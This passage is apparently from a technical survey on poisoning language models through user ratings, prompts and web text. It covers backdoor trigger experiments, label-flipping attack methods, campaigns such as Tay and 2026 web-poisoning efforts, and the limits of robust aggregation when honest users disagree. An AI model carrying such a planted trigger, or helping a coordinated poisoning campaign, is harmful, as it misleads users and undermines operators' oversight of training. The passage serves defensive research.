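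Clean records can cancel the poison if they push in the opposite direction, but records without the trigger are unlikely to do so. The calculation also assumes that the operator keeps $\eta$ and $B$ fixed. If the operator used larger batches for a larger dataset, each poisoned record would count for less. Souly and colleagues suggest another reason: larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the extra clean data.

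The researchers repeated the test on fine-tuning, the later training stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger phrase followed. Raising the amount of harmless data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed how often the trigger worked. GPT-3.5-turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service, showed the same pattern. The models still refused harmful requests without the trigger, and their scores on standard tests were about the same.

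These fine-tuning experiments resemble user feedback more closely than the gibberish experiments do, but the attacker wrote the model's answers as well as the questions. The models learned by imitating those answers, without ratings or preference labels. The behaviour also depended on a phrase that ordinary data did not contain. Souly and colleagues did not test preference tuning, or whether a trigger planted in early training would survive the later stages of a commercial model's training. In a separate test, a trigger that switched the model from English to German gradually weakened as training continued on clean text.

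Evidence from preference learning partly conflicts with the constant-number finding. *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) tested 21 models against attackers who could edit the preference data directly, and the damage grew with the logarithm of the poisoned share. Each tenfold increase in the share would add about the same amount of damage. This doesn't refute the constant-number finding, because the share and the number rise together in a dataset of fixed size. Separating their effects would require holding the number of poisoned ratings fixed while adding clean ones. Hilel and colleagues did something like this, but only with up to 10,000 clean examples, all of them unrelated.

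If a few hundred people promoted an obscure product, the operator's millions of ratings on cooking and homework would probably offer little protection. The same people would have much more trouble promoting a claim about a famous politician, because many other users would also rate answers on that subject.

### Poisoning with prompts alone

Some attacks don't need ratings. *The Dark Side of Human Feedback* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2024) studied an operator that collects users' prompts, has the model answer them and scores the answers with its own reward model. Users never see or influence the scores. But if a prompt draws a toxic answer that the reward model mistakenly scores highly, training will reinforce the toxicity.

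The attackers wanted the model to become toxic whenever a chosen word, such as a politician's name, appeared in the prompt. In the simpler method, they ran many prompts through GPT-2, a small older model, and kept those whose answers were toxic but scored well on a stand-in reward model. In the other, they started from a toxic sentence that scored well and searched for a prefix that would make a model repeat it. They then added the trigger word to these prompts and submitted them as ordinary users.

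InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant, received about 38 prompts per user. Chen and colleagues use this figure to estimate that two to ten attackers could supply 1% of a training set of 4,000 to 20,000 prompts, or 40 to 200 prompts. The estimate is reasonable for a dataset of that size. Supplying 1% of a dataset with millions of prompts would take far more attackers, but they might not need to reach 1% if the constant-number finding applied here.

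Chen and colleagues report that when 1% of the prompts were poisoned, the trigger word raised toxicity in the seven-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 by 26.5% with one method and 226.9% with the other. The results at higher poisoning rates are uneven.

| Share of poisoned prompts | Selected prompts: rise in toxicity with the trigger | Optimised prompts: rise in toxicity with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
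| 1% | 26.5% | 226.9% |
| 5% | 7.6% | 36.2% |
| 10% | 39.6% | 37.1% |
| 20% | 157.4% | 79.4% |
| 50% | 50.4% | 56.4% |

Both methods did less damage at 5% poison than at 1%, although a reliable attack should usually do more damage with more poison. The 226.9% is a relative increase from a low starting point, as the toxicity score rose from 0.078 to 0.254 on a scale that ends at one. Results on smaller models were also uneven. On one model with 125 million parameters, responses to the trigger were less toxic after training with the selected prompts than after clean training.

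The reward models were mostly small classifiers for toxic language, which probably make more mistakes than a commercial operator's reward model. Chen and colleagues also expect commercial assistants to refuse many of the prompts. Their numbers are therefore weak evidence about current products. The attack still matters for any defence based on ratings, because the users submit no ratings that an operator could discard or cap.

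### Campaigns on record

Groups tried to corrupt systems that learn from the public long before chat assistants existed. The best-known target was Tay, a chatbot for young Americans that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016. Within a day it was posting racist and offensive messages, and Microsoft blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" who exploited a vulnerability. The company took Tay offline and deleted as many as 96,000 of its tweets, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft says It's Deeply Sorry for Racist and Offensive Tweets by Tay* (2016).

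People attacked Microsoft's chatbot Tay by sending it ordinary messages. Some of its offensive tweets repeated text at users' request, which requires no learning, while others were its own replies. PCWorld reported that many people believed Tay also absorbed the phrases it repeated, but Microsoft never explained how the attack worked. Microsoft had expected Tay to improve through conversation, according to its statement in the AI Incident Database, so it had planned for some kind of learning. It is not publicly known whether the attack changed any model weights. Microsoft also said in the statement that it had used filters, user studies and stress tests before the launch, but these did not prepare it for a group acting together.

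Spam filters are a closer parallel to brigaded ratings. Webmail providers let people mark a message as spam or not spam, and use the votes to sort later messages. *Spam or ham?*, which drew on four months of votes at a large webmail provider, describes spammers who controlled many hijacked accounts through bots and used them to vote "not spam" on their own messages. The filter then treated spam as legitimate, and the spammers could send from the same addresses for longer.

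In this attack, false votes cast with the rating button affected how the filter treated later mail. They may not have changed the weights of a trained model, because a filter can also act on votes by keeping a reputation score for each sender. The hijacked accounts belonged to real customers, so checking that each account had a genuine owner would not have caught them. Similar vote rigging could distort the public leaderboards that rank chatbots by users' choices.

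The campaigns reported in 2026 mostly used text published on the open web instead. An assistant may find such text through a search while answering a question, which affects that answer but leaves the model unchanged. The operator may also include the text in the training data for a later model, where it affects the weights. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) makes a similar distinction between inputs designed to fool a trained classifier and false data fed into its training.

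In February 2026, a journalist published a fake article on his own website ranking himself first among technology reporters at eating hot dogs. Within about 24 hours, ChatGPT and Google's AI products were repeating the claim and citing the article, according to Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data*. Despite that title, the speed and the citations suggest that the products found the article through search rather than training, since operators don't normally retrain and release a model within a day of a page appearing. That month, the OECD's AI incident database recorded demonstrations of the same weakness in *AI Chatbots Manipulated to Spread Misinformation via Simple Online Tricks* (2026), which reported no change to the models.

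A Reddit group devoted to poisoning AI systems has worked on a larger scale. It began in January 2026 and had 46,000 followers by August, according to *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (Gray, 2026). Members posted a false story that Donald Trump had died of rabies, and DuckDuckGo's AI search summary repeated it. *When the Internet Lies to AI* dates the episode to June and describes it as an experiment in whether AI systems would pick up the story. A search summary draws on current web pages, so this too is evidence about search, not about altered weights.

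The movement's larger aim is to spoil the training data of future models. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* presents this as a possibility and names no model that has become less reliable as a result. Lawfare describes state-backed propaganda outlets that imitate legitimate news sites, often mainly to get false claims into AI models. Their text could reach an assistant through search or training, and the fact that a chatbot repeats it doesn't show which.

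A group with 46,000 followers could easily publish 250 documents, but the documents in the experiments by Souly and colleagues were certain to enter the training data, and no other text contradicted the response they trained the model to give to a particular phrase. A false report of a president's death has to get past the operator's data filters and then compete with an enormous amount of accurate text about him.

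## Can poisoned data do what a crafted gradient can?

A rating affects the model only through the gradient that the operator computes from it. Users can therefore cause only updates that some rated conversation would produce, while an attacker who submits gradients directly can send any update. Depending on the setting, this restriction makes anywhere from almost no difference to a large difference in the harm an attacker can do.

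### The updates each attacker can cause

*Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier, 2024) compared attackers by the set of gradients each can produce. *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi, 2025) added an attacker who can only change labels. The last row of this table extends the comparison to an assistant's users.

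| What the attacker chooses | Updates the attacker can cause |
|---|---|
| The update itself | Any list of $d$ numbers |
| The raw values of a training example | The gradient of any input, even an impossible one such as an image with negative brightness |
| A valid training example | The gradient of any real image or text with any allowed label |
| Labels on existing examples | For each example, one gradient per allowed label |
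| A prompt and a rating | The gradient of a conversation in which the model wrote the answer |

Each of the first three sets contains the one below it. Users' ratings are a subset of the valid training examples but only partly overlap with label changes on existing data. A user can add a conversation about a new subject but can't change someone else's label.

Poisoned data can produce far fewer gradients than an attacker can craft directly. A CIFAR10 image has only 3,072 numbers, far fewer than the parameters of most modern networks, so no single image can produce more than a small part of the possible gradients. Users have even less freedom, because they need the model to write the text they want to reward. In *LLM Hypnosis*, the preference for false statements was 97% without this constraint and at most 65% with it.

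*Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2023) shows that an attacker can do much more damage by editing a model's parameters than by poisoning its training data. In a test on a small network that classifies handwritten digits, adding 3% poisoned images and retraining reduced accuracy from 99.1% to 98.0%. Editing the parameters directly reduced it to 73.2%, even though the parameters moved less than in the first attack. The poisoned images may have been badly chosen, so this comparison alone doesn't rule out more damaging ones.

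### What one flipped preference label does

Preference labels are simple enough to analyze exactly. For a DPO record in which a user preferred answer $a$ to answer $b$, let $h = s_a - s_b$ be the gap between the tuned model's implied rewards for the two answers, where $s$ is the implied reward in the DPO loss.

The record's loss is $-\log\sigma(h)$, and its gradient is $-\sigma(-h)\nabla h$. If an attacker flips the label, the loss becomes $-\log\sigma(-h)$ and the gradient becomes $\sigma(h)\nabla h$. The flip has changed the gradient by

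$$\sigma(h)\nabla h + \sigma(-h)\nabla h = \nabla h,$$

because $\sigma(h)+\sigma(-h)=1$. If $h$ is 2, the gradient goes from $-0.12\,\nabla h$ to $0.88\,\nabla h$. If $h$ is −2, it goes from $-0.88\,\nabla h$ to $0.12\,\nabla h$. The change is exactly $\nabla h$ both times, whether or not the model already agreed with the honest label.

A log-linear policy is a simplified model that describes each answer by a fixed list of features $\psi$ and makes its probability proportional to $e^{\psi\cdot\theta}$. For this policy, $\nabla h$ equals $\beta(\psi(x,a)-\psi(x,b))$, which doesn't depend on $\theta$, so ten flipped labels add the same ten vectors to the total gradient throughout training.

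Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) prove the same result in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*. They also show that the identity holds for any differentiable policy, including a neural network, but that $\nabla h$ then usually changes with the parameters. The effect of a flipped label in a language model's training data therefore depends on the model's parameters when training reaches that record.

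### Choosing which labels to flip

Yang and colleagues use the fixed vectors to plan an attack. The attacker chooses a target model with parameters $\theta^\dagger$ and computes $g^\dagger$, the gradient of the clean loss at $\theta^\dagger$. If the flipped labels' vectors add up to $-g^\dagger$, the total gradient at the target is zero, and training will end there because the loss they study has only one minimum.

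Finding the smallest suitable set of flips is computationally hard in general. The Binary-Aware Lattice Attack, one of their two methods, searches whole-number combinations of the vectors and penalises large coefficients, since an attacker can flip each label only once. The Binary Matching Pursuit Attack, the other method, is greedy. It picks the vector most closely aligned with what remains of the target, subtracts it and repeats until it runs out of flips or the remainder is small enough.

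The vectors also give a minimum number of flips. If every feature list has length at most one, a single flip can change the gradient by at most $2\beta$, so the attacker needs at least

$$\frac{\|g^\dagger\|}{2\beta}$$

flips. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a target gradient of length 20, that is 100 flips.

The direction of the vectors matters too. The sum of ten vectors of length one has a length of about 3.2 if they are all at right angles to each other, but 10 if they all point the same way. Yang and colleagues use this to derive conditions under which no attack with a given number of flips can succeed. A campaign that repeatedly rewards similar answers on one subject would probably produce vectors that point in nearly the same direction, which makes coordination valuable even when each participant contributes little.

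The researchers tested the methods on the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, using features from a small frozen language model. In one test they secretly selected seven of 50 preference pairs, computed the target that flipping those seven would produce, and gave the target to both methods. Both found all seven. The greedy method took about 0.14 milliseconds and the lattice method 0.69 seconds. After retraining, the policy was 0.224 from the clean one. In related runs, the distance from the target policy was about 0.012.

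These tests are less threatening than they may sound. The researchers built each target from a set of flips, so they knew that a solution existed. An attacker who starts with a desired behaviour can't know that any set of flips will produce it. The distance to the target also stayed small even when the methods picked many wrong labels, so a small distance is weak evidence of precise control. The attacker needs to know the features and be able to change other people's labels. The trained policy only ranked fixed answers and did not write text.

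### Adding ratings instead of flipping them

Users mostly add their own labels rather than flip existing ones. Let $h$ now be the reward the model assigns to the campaign's preferred answer minus the reward it assigns to the other answer. An added record pushes the model along $\nabla h$ with strength $\sigma(-h)$, which falls from nearly one to nearly zero as $h$ rises from very negative to very positive. Flipping a label has a stronger effect because it also removes an honest one.

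Lu and colleagues show how this fading limits an attacker. Training can settle at a target only if the poisoned gradients cancel the clean ones there. For least-squares regression, an attacker who can choose extreme values needs only a tiny share of poisoned data. Logistic regression is different, and log-linear DPO has the same mathematical form. In DPO, a record's pull away from the reference model, measured along the line from the reference to the target, is

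$$h\,\sigma(-h) = \frac{h}{1+e^h} \le 0.28.$$

No record can exceed this limit, however extreme its contents. If clean records oppose the attack with an average strength of 0.14, the attacker needs at least one poisoned record for every two clean ones to offset them.

This is compatible with the finding by Souly and colleagues that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share, although the two seem to conflict. Suppose the target differs from the reference only on one obscure subject. Ratings on other subjects then have $h=0$ and don't pull back. Adding a million of them lowers the average pull of the clean data but raises the number of clean records in the same proportion, so the attacker still needs the same number of poisoned records.

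Honest ratings on the same subject are far more effective. If a target gives the campaign's answer a lead of $h=2$, each poisoned record on that pair of answers pulls with strength 0.24, and each honest record that contradicts it pulls back with strength 1.76. The campaign therefore needs about seven ratings for each honest one to hold the model there. These figures apply to a log-linear model with no other forces on it, and a language model could behave differently.

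### When the two attacks are equivalent

Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, proved that the restriction to data can cost an attacker almost nothing. They studied personalised federated learning, in which each user $n$ has a personal model $\theta_n$ as well as a shared model $\rho$. The system minimises

$$\sum_n \mathcal{L}_n(\theta_n,\mathcal{D}_n) + \sum_n \mathcal{R}(\rho,\theta_n).$$

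The first term fits each personal model to its user's data. The second keeps the personal models close to the shared one, for example by penalizing the distance between them with $\lambda\|\rho-\theta_n\|^2$.

According to the theorem, if an attacker can bring the shared model to a chosen target by sending gradients that converge to a fixed vector, then some poisoned dataset can bring the model as close to that target as the attacker likes. The converse also holds.

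The proof converts the gradient attack into a data attack in two steps. The attacker first finds a personal model that would produce the same gradient on the shared model as the final malicious gradient $g^\infty$. With the squared penalty, that model is $\theta^\dagger - g^\infty/(2\lambda)$. The attacker then makes up questions, answers them as this model would, and submits enough question-answer pairs for the system to learn the model. The second step relies on local PAC* learning, the property that a user who supplies enough data consistent with a preferred model eventually gets that model, whatever data others supply.

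The theorem also requires a constant learning rate and convex losses, which have no separate valleys for training to get stuck in. It doesn't cover gradient attacks that keep changing, and it doesn't limit how much data the attacker needs. In linear regression a single example is enough, but its values grow with the number of users and would look very odd. If the attacker uses examples of ordinary size, the number of examples needed grows with the square of the number of users.

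In an experiment on handwritten digits, the attack needed much less data. Ten honest users had 60,000 images between them, and the attacker submitted 2,000. The shared model learned to classify each digit as the next one up, and 9 as 0. Some of the poisoned images had pixel values outside the normal range. A version that used only valid values also worked but needed significantly more data.

Because of the equivalence, known limits on defences against malicious gradients also apply to poisoned data. If $F$ of $N$ users are attackers, no algorithm can guarantee that the shared model's distance from the honest average will be less than $F/(N-F)$ times the largest disagreement between two honest users. That factor is 0.11 when 10 of 100 users are attackers and 0.67 when 40 are.

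The theorem generally doesn't cover deep networks, because swapping two neurons changes a network's parameters without changing what it computes, so a user's data can't single out one set of parameters. Farhadkhani and colleagues argue that the theory still applies if training changes only the last layer. The attacker must then be able to create an input that produces any chosen values at that layer, which would be difficult for someone who can only write prompts and rate answers.

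### Turning malicious gradients into images

Bouaziz and colleagues tested data poisoning on a deep network. Their attacker sees the current weights before every training step and has a separate sample of similar data. The attacker uses this sample to compute a malicious gradient, then searches for images whose gradients match it most closely, keeping every pixel within the valid range. The images go into the next training batch, and the attacker repeats the process at the following step. The method adapts gradient inversion, which others had used to reconstruct private training images from their gradients.

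The most successful version imitated Little is Enough, an attack that shifts the average honest gradient by a multiple of each parameter's normal variation so that the malicious update doesn't stand out. On CIFAR10, with plain averaging and stochastic gradient descent, 1% poisoned images made training collapse in three of four runs, leaving the network no better than chance. Multi-Krum set to tolerate 10% bad updates did not reliably help. With 5% poison, it accepted 91% of the malicious images, and accuracy fell drastically.

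Restricting attackers to real images did weaken the attack when the researchers used Adam, an optimiser that rescales each parameter's updates. When attackers could send gradients directly, 1% reduced accuracy to about 10%, which is chance for ten classes. With images, the same share reduced the best accuracy only from 67.1% to 66.3%. Even 20% reduced it only to 62.1%, although training took 22 passes through the data to reach its best result instead of four. Developers usually train language models with Adam or a close relative, so the Adam results are probably more relevant here.

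An attacker may not need to create images. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi studied an attacker who could only change the labels on existing examples, but could read the model's weights at every round. The attacker flips the labels that do most to turn the average gradient away from its honest direction. Flipping 5% of labels was enough to reduce accuracy or make training unstable. The attack also worked against the median and the trimmed mean, where its effect approached that of Little is Enough. For the same number of flips, the attacker could do more damage by choosing from a large set of examples than by flipping a larger share of a small one.

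### The gap in stability

Theory also shows a difference between the two attackers if one measures stability, as Boudou and colleagues did. Stability here means how much the model's loss on any example can change when one honest training example changes. An unstable model may do well on its training data and badly on new data.

Suppose $f$ of $n$ clients are dishonest and the server uses SMEA, which averages the group of $n-f$ updates with the least spread. For convex losses, poisoned data adds instability of order $f/(n-f)$. Arbitrary updates can add at least the order of $\sqrt{f/(n-2f)}$ once a third or more of the clients are dishonest. With 40 dishonest clients out of 100, the two terms are

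$$\frac{40}{60} \approx 0.67 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sqrt{\frac{40}{20}} \approx 1.41.$$

With 49, they are 0.96 and 4.95. The formulas leave out constants, so these numbers show how the two threats grow but don't predict actual errors.

A case with three clients shows how data alone can cause instability. The clients' updates are 0, −1 and 0.99, and SMEA averages the closest two, 0 and 0.99, to get 0.495. If changing one training example moves the first client's update to −0.1, the closest two become −0.1 and −1, and the output becomes −0.55, which reverses the direction of training. If the third client is dishonest, it could create this situation by choosing data that produces the update 0.99.

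A gradient-level attacker can also send an update larger than any real example would produce. It can wait to see what the honest clients send before choosing its update, whereas a data poisoner has to commit to its dataset before training begins. In simulations with 15 clients, arbitrary updates did more damage than the worst poisoned data for every number of attackers from one to seven. It is still unknown whether the damage also grows at a faster rate when fewer than a third of clients are dishonest.

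The gap disappears when we measure only how well the final model fits the honest clients' training data, because the worst-case guarantees on that measure are of the same order for both threats. Boudou and colleagues note that the 2022 equivalence applies to ordinary averaging and not to robust rules, so the gap doesn't contradict it.

They suggest that federated systems use cryptographic proofs to check that each client computed its update correctly from a dataset it had committed to in advance. This would prevent attackers from submitting crafted gradients, but not from poisoning their data. An assistant's operator is already protected against crafted gradients because it computes every gradient itself.

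### Users who cannot see the weights

The most damaging data attacks above depend on information that users of a commercial assistant don't have. Bouaziz and colleagues' attacker reads the weights and makes new images at every step. Members of a feedback campaign see only the released model's answers, and their ratings are fixed by the time the operator trains on them. They could rehearse on an open model, and El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi discuss a similar approach using a substitute model. But the commercial model may respond differently to the same ratings.

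A guarantee that holds for any update also holds for updates that come from ratings, so robust aggregation is a reasonable candidate defence even though its designers had a stronger attacker in mind. To use the guarantee, the operator would have to compute one update per participant and be confident that most participants were honest. But an attack that defeats a defence with crafted gradients may be impossible with ratings, as the Adam results suggest.

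However, the robustness guarantee only limits how far the combined update can be from the honest average, and teaching a model one false claim about an obscure product might take a change well within that limit. The experiments by Bouaziz and colleagues and by El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi measured overall accuracy, not targeted changes of this kind.

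## When honest users disagree

Robust aggregation works best when honest participants send similar updates. Users often disagree when rating an assistant's answers, and they can do so honestly. For example, one user may mark down a blunt answer that another marks up. A rule that filters out unusual updates may then discard updates from honest users and keep those from dishonest ones.

### One hundred coordinated votes

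Suppose 900 people honestly vote an answer up (1) or down (0), and a campaign adds 100 down votes. The operator wants to know what share of the honest raters approve. It can average all 1,000 votes, take the median, or use a 10% trimmed mean, which drops the 100 lowest and 100 highest votes and averages the other 800.

| | 60% of honest raters approve | 52% of honest raters approve |
|---|---|---|
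| Up votes out of 1,000 | 540 | 468 |
| Mean | 0.54 | 0.468 |
| 10% trimmed mean | 0.55 | 0.46 |
| Median | Approve | Disapprove |

Trimming helps a little when honest approval is 60% but does harm when it is 52%. It removes 100 votes of each kind, which moves the result further towards whichever side is ahead. At 52%, the campaign has already put the down votes ahead, so trimming increases their share. The median flips from approve to disapprove whenever honest approval is between 50% and about 55.6%.

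No single vote here is an outlier, because at 60% approval 360 honest people also voted down, and their votes look exactly like the campaign's. A down vote picked at random has a 22% chance of coming from a campaigner.

A more sophisticated rule would not help much. The same tally of 540 to 460 could come from 900 honest raters of whom only 440 approve, plus a campaign of 100 up votes, which would make honest approval 48.9% instead of 60%. A rule that uses only the votes must give the same estimate in both cases, so it will be wrong by at least 5.6 percentage points in one of them. The plain mean is wrong by 6 points if honest approval is 60% and by 5.1 if it is 48.9%, which is close to the best possible.

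Trimming also has a drawback when nobody is cheating. If 900 of 1,000 honest raters approve, the 10% trimmed mean drops all 100 dissenters, and the result is unanimous approval. Farhadkhani and colleagues argue that removing outliers in content moderation or language can amount to ignoring minorities' views, which they call highly unethical. They add that where there is no clear ground truth, a strategic user can always claim that their data are honest.

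The same thing happens with model updates. In *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) trained a digit classifier with 20 honest clients and no attackers, on data in which some digits were much rarer than others. Plain averaging reached 98.8% accuracy whether or not the clients held similar data. When their data differed, accuracy fell from 97.7% to 80.4% with the median and from 98.0% to 89.9% with Krum, because the model learned only the two or three most common digits.

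Karimireddy and colleagues also designed an attack that exploits this weakness. Five of 25 clients copied the updates of one honest client, which no filter can detect from the updates alone. When clients' data differed, accuracy fell to 37.3% under Krum and 64.3% under the median, but only to 92.7% under plain averaging. One robust rule, centred clipping, did nearly as well as averaging, at 91.5%. It starts from a guess at the average and limits how far any single update can move the result from that guess. A feedback campaign could similarly find a minority of honest users whose ratings suit its aims and add more ratings like theirs.

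Their proposed repair, bucketing, puts the updates into random groups, averages each group and applies the robust rule to the group averages, which differ less than individual updates do. But one dishonest client can corrupt a whole group's average, so groups of $s$ can multiply the dishonest share by up to $s$. Allouah and colleagues proved that no group size is guaranteed to reduce heterogeneity in the worst case. In the voting example, a group of ten would contain one campaigner on average, and the trimmed mean of the group averages would be close to 0.54, so bucketing would restore the campaign's influence along with that of honest minorities.

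### When the plain average is the safer rule

Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, proved a general result of this kind. They assume that a fraction $\delta$ of clients have false labels but compute their updates as prescribed. Let $\nabla f$ be the average gradient of the honest clients. Two numbers describe the situation, each an upper limit that holds for every setting of the model's parameters:

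$$\|\nabla f_w - \nabla f\| \le \xi \ \text{ for honest clients}, \qquad \|\nabla \tilde f_w - \nabla f\| \le A \ \text{ for poisoned clients}.$$

The heterogeneity $\xi$ is how far an honest client can be from the honest average, and the disturbance $A$ is how far a poisoned client can be from it. In the voting example at 60% approval, both are 0.6, because a zero is 0.6 away from the honest average whether it comes from a campaigner or from an honest person who voted down.

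If a fraction $\delta$ of the clients are each at most $A$ away from the honest average, they can move the overall average by at most $\delta A$. That is $0.1 \times 0.6 = 0.06$ in the example, exactly the error of the mean. A robust rule has a different guarantee. Its output is within $\rho\xi$ of the honest average, where the coefficient $\rho$ depends on the rule and cannot be lower than $\delta/(1-2\delta)$ when up to a third of clients are poisoned. However long training lasts, the squared gradient may keep an error of order

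$$\delta^2A^2 \ \text{ for the mean}, \qquad \rho^2\xi^2 \ \text{ for a robust rule}.$$

The omitted constants are the same for both. Peng and colleagues also proved that no algorithm that ignores which client is which can guarantee an error of lower order than $\delta^2\min(A^2,\xi^2)$. Their proof constructs two situations in which the clients send the same updates but different clients are honest, much like the two explanations for the tally of 540.

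If $A$ is no larger than $\xi$, the mean therefore does as well as any such algorithm can, up to a constant. The next table compares the rules when $A$ and $\xi$ are of similar size. FABA repeatedly discards the update furthest from the average. The last two columns give the formulas' values, in multiples of $\xi^2$, when 10% and 30% of clients are poisoned.

| Rule | Order of the remaining error | 10% poisoned | 30% poisoned |
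|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | $\delta^2\xi^2/(1-2\delta)^2$ | 0.016 | 0.56 |
| Centred clipping | $\delta\xi^2$ | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| FABA | $\delta^2\xi^2/(1-3\delta)^2$ | 0.020 | 9.0 |
| Mean | $\delta^2\xi^2$ | 0.010 | 0.09 |
| Lower bound | $\delta^2\xi^2$ | 0.010 | 0.09 |

These are guarantees with constants left out, so a rule's actual error may be much smaller. The comparison also slightly favors the trimmed mean, because it omits a factor in that rule's full bound that can grow with the number of honest clients.

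The result makes sense because robust rules protect against clients that send extreme updates, such as −1,000,000, and someone who can only change labels cannot do that. For softmax regression, a standard classification model, Peng and colleagues showed that the sizes of the inputs set the same kind of limit on both $A$ and $\xi$. When each honest client holds a single class of data, $\xi$ is already of the same order as its limit, so false labels can't put a client much further out than honest clients already are. The robust rule then adds little protection, but it still ignores or shrinks some honest updates.

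### What ten clients showed

In the experiments, one of ten clients was poisoned. In some, it relabelled each digit $b$ as $9-b$, and in others, it used the label to which the current model gave the lowest probability. With softmax regression and the same mix of digits on every client, the mean was clearly less accurate than the robust rules. When each client held only one digit, every rule fell short of the accuracy reached without an attack, but the mean came closest. In that setting, the poisoned client held all the examples of its digit, so no honest client could correct its false labels.

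Peng and colleagues also trained a small neural network while varying how much the clients' data differed and how many of the poisoned client's labels were false. The table shows some of the accuracies. LFighter, a defence designed to counter false labels, groups similar updates and discards small, tight clusters.

| Clients' data | False labels on the poisoned client | Mean | Centred clipping | FABA | LFighter | Trimmed mean |
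|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | All | 94.2% | 93.8% | 94.2% | 94.4% | 93.7% |
| Fairly different | 40% | 94.2% | 92.7% | 92.3% | 92.0% | 89.4% |
| Fairly different | All | 83.3% | 83.1% | 94.3% | 94.5% | 80.5% |
| Very different | None | 94.6% | 91.6% | 86.8% | 86.8% | 80.1% |
| Very different | All | 85.1% | 82.8% | 77.3% | 81.6% | 72.6% |

With very different data, the trimmed mean scored more than 14 points below the plain mean even when there were no false labels. But the paper's title is too broad, since FABA and LFighter beat the mean by 11 points with fairly different data and every label false. The researchers make a narrower recommendation, which is to use the mean when clients' data differ enough, or when the false labels cause a disturbance comparable to the differences among honest clients.

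Ratings probably meet that condition on contested subjects, because a thumbs-down can only push against an answer and honest users are already pushing in both directions. Where nearly all honest users agree, $\xi$ is small, so a campaign against the consensus stands out and a robust rule has outliers to remove. LFighter would be risky for opinions in either case, since a small community whose members agree with one another also forms a small, tight cluster.

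The plain mean is not safe either, since the campaign also pulled it below one half when honest approval was 52%. The lower bound applies only to algorithms that ignore clients' identities, so an operator that wants to do better has to use information besides the updates, such as an account's history or the text of the conversation.

### A sincere community and an attacker can look the same

Jiang and colleagues, whose federated DPO is meant for organisations such as hospitals and legal clinics, illustrate the problem with a medical example. A community that distrusts medical institutions might prefer answers that cast doubt on official advice, and an attacker spreading medical misinformation might label the same answers the same way. If the prompts, answers and labels match, so do the gradients, and no calculation on the gradients can distinguish the sincere client from the attacker. The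 client's motive is then unidentifiable in the statistical sense, because different motives would produce the same data.

They suggest two partial remedies but say neither solves the underlying problem. One is to appoint a few trusted "anchor" clients and reject updates that are too long or that point in a very different direction from the anchors' updates. If the anchors are hospitals, the filter would probably reject updates from both the distrustful community and the attacker, but it would accept both if the anchors included an organisation from that community. Anchors can stop an attacker whose updates don't resemble any trusted group's, but on a contested subject the outcome depends on whom the operator decided to trust.

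Anchors work better when a task has right answers. *FUSE* (2026) uses a small trusted set of labelled data in a form of federated learning that gives extra weight to clients for whom the model performs poorly. Those clients legitimately send larger updates, so the server can't treat size as a sign of malice. Across its benchmarks, the method improved accuracy under the worst attack by 3.9 to 30.1 percentage points over the strongest alternative. It still rejected up to 9.7% of the honest updates from the poorly served clients the weighting was meant to help. An operator can collect correct labels for photographs, but none exist for how blunt an assistant should be.

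The other remedy is to test a client's preferences on safe prompts, those where the operator already knows what good behaviour looks like. This could catch someone who prefers dangerous answers on every topic. It would miss a campaign that promotes one product and rates everything else honestly, because its members would pass every test that didn't mention the product. But the sincere community might fail if the safe prompts included questions about vaccines.

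*Fairis* (2026) addresses a similar gap, in which attackers make a model unfair to some groups while barely changing its overall accuracy. Their updates have normal lengths and directions, so rules based on distance can't detect them. The proposed defence scores fairness directly and weights participants by that score. This is sensible if the operator can say in advance what it wants to protect, but it helps less against a campaign whose subject nobody anticipated.

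For future work, Jiang and colleagues suggest assuming that honest clients' preferences all lie within a fixed Wasserstein distance of a shared starting point, and treating anyone further away as an attacker. Wasserstein distance measures how much probability must move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. This would give the operator a clear criterion for exclusion, but it would count users as honest only if their preferences weren't too unusual. It would exclude a sincere community with extreme views, and a patient attacker could avoid exclusion by staying just inside the limit.

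No one has yet shown how well the two remedies work on preferences. Jiang and colleagues ran a small experiment with five clients, 120 preference pairs and a model of about 16 million parameters, but it tested other parts of their proposal. They compared five training methods and did not test any of them against a dishonest client.

### Organised users who mean what they say

Some campaigns are sincere. For example, social media users have shared screenshots of harmful posts instead of the posts themselves so that the ranking algorithm wouldn't promote them. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) began a line of research on groups like this, which coordinate the data they give a company to change what its model learns. Hardt and colleagues call their approach "decidedly not adversarial" because the members are pursuing their own legitimate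 interests, which differ from the company's.

In their model, a fraction $\alpha$ of the population joins the group. The members add a signal to their data, such as an unusual formatting mark in a résumé, and attach a label they want, such as a sought-after skill. The group succeeds when the trained classifier gives that label to anyone who uses the signal. If the classifier is the best possible for the data it receives, the success rate is at least

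$$S(\alpha) \ge 1 - \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\,u\,\Delta.$$

Here $u$ is the share of everyone's ordinary data that already contains the signal. $\Delta$ measures how much more likely the strongest competing label is than the group's label on those data. In the hardest case, $\Delta = 1$, a group of 0.1% of the population is enough to guarantee 90% success if one ordinary record in 10,000 contains the signal. If one record in ten contains it, the same guarantee requires half the population. In a 2024 revision, Hardt and colleagues corrected a further term, which accounts for suboptimal classifiers.

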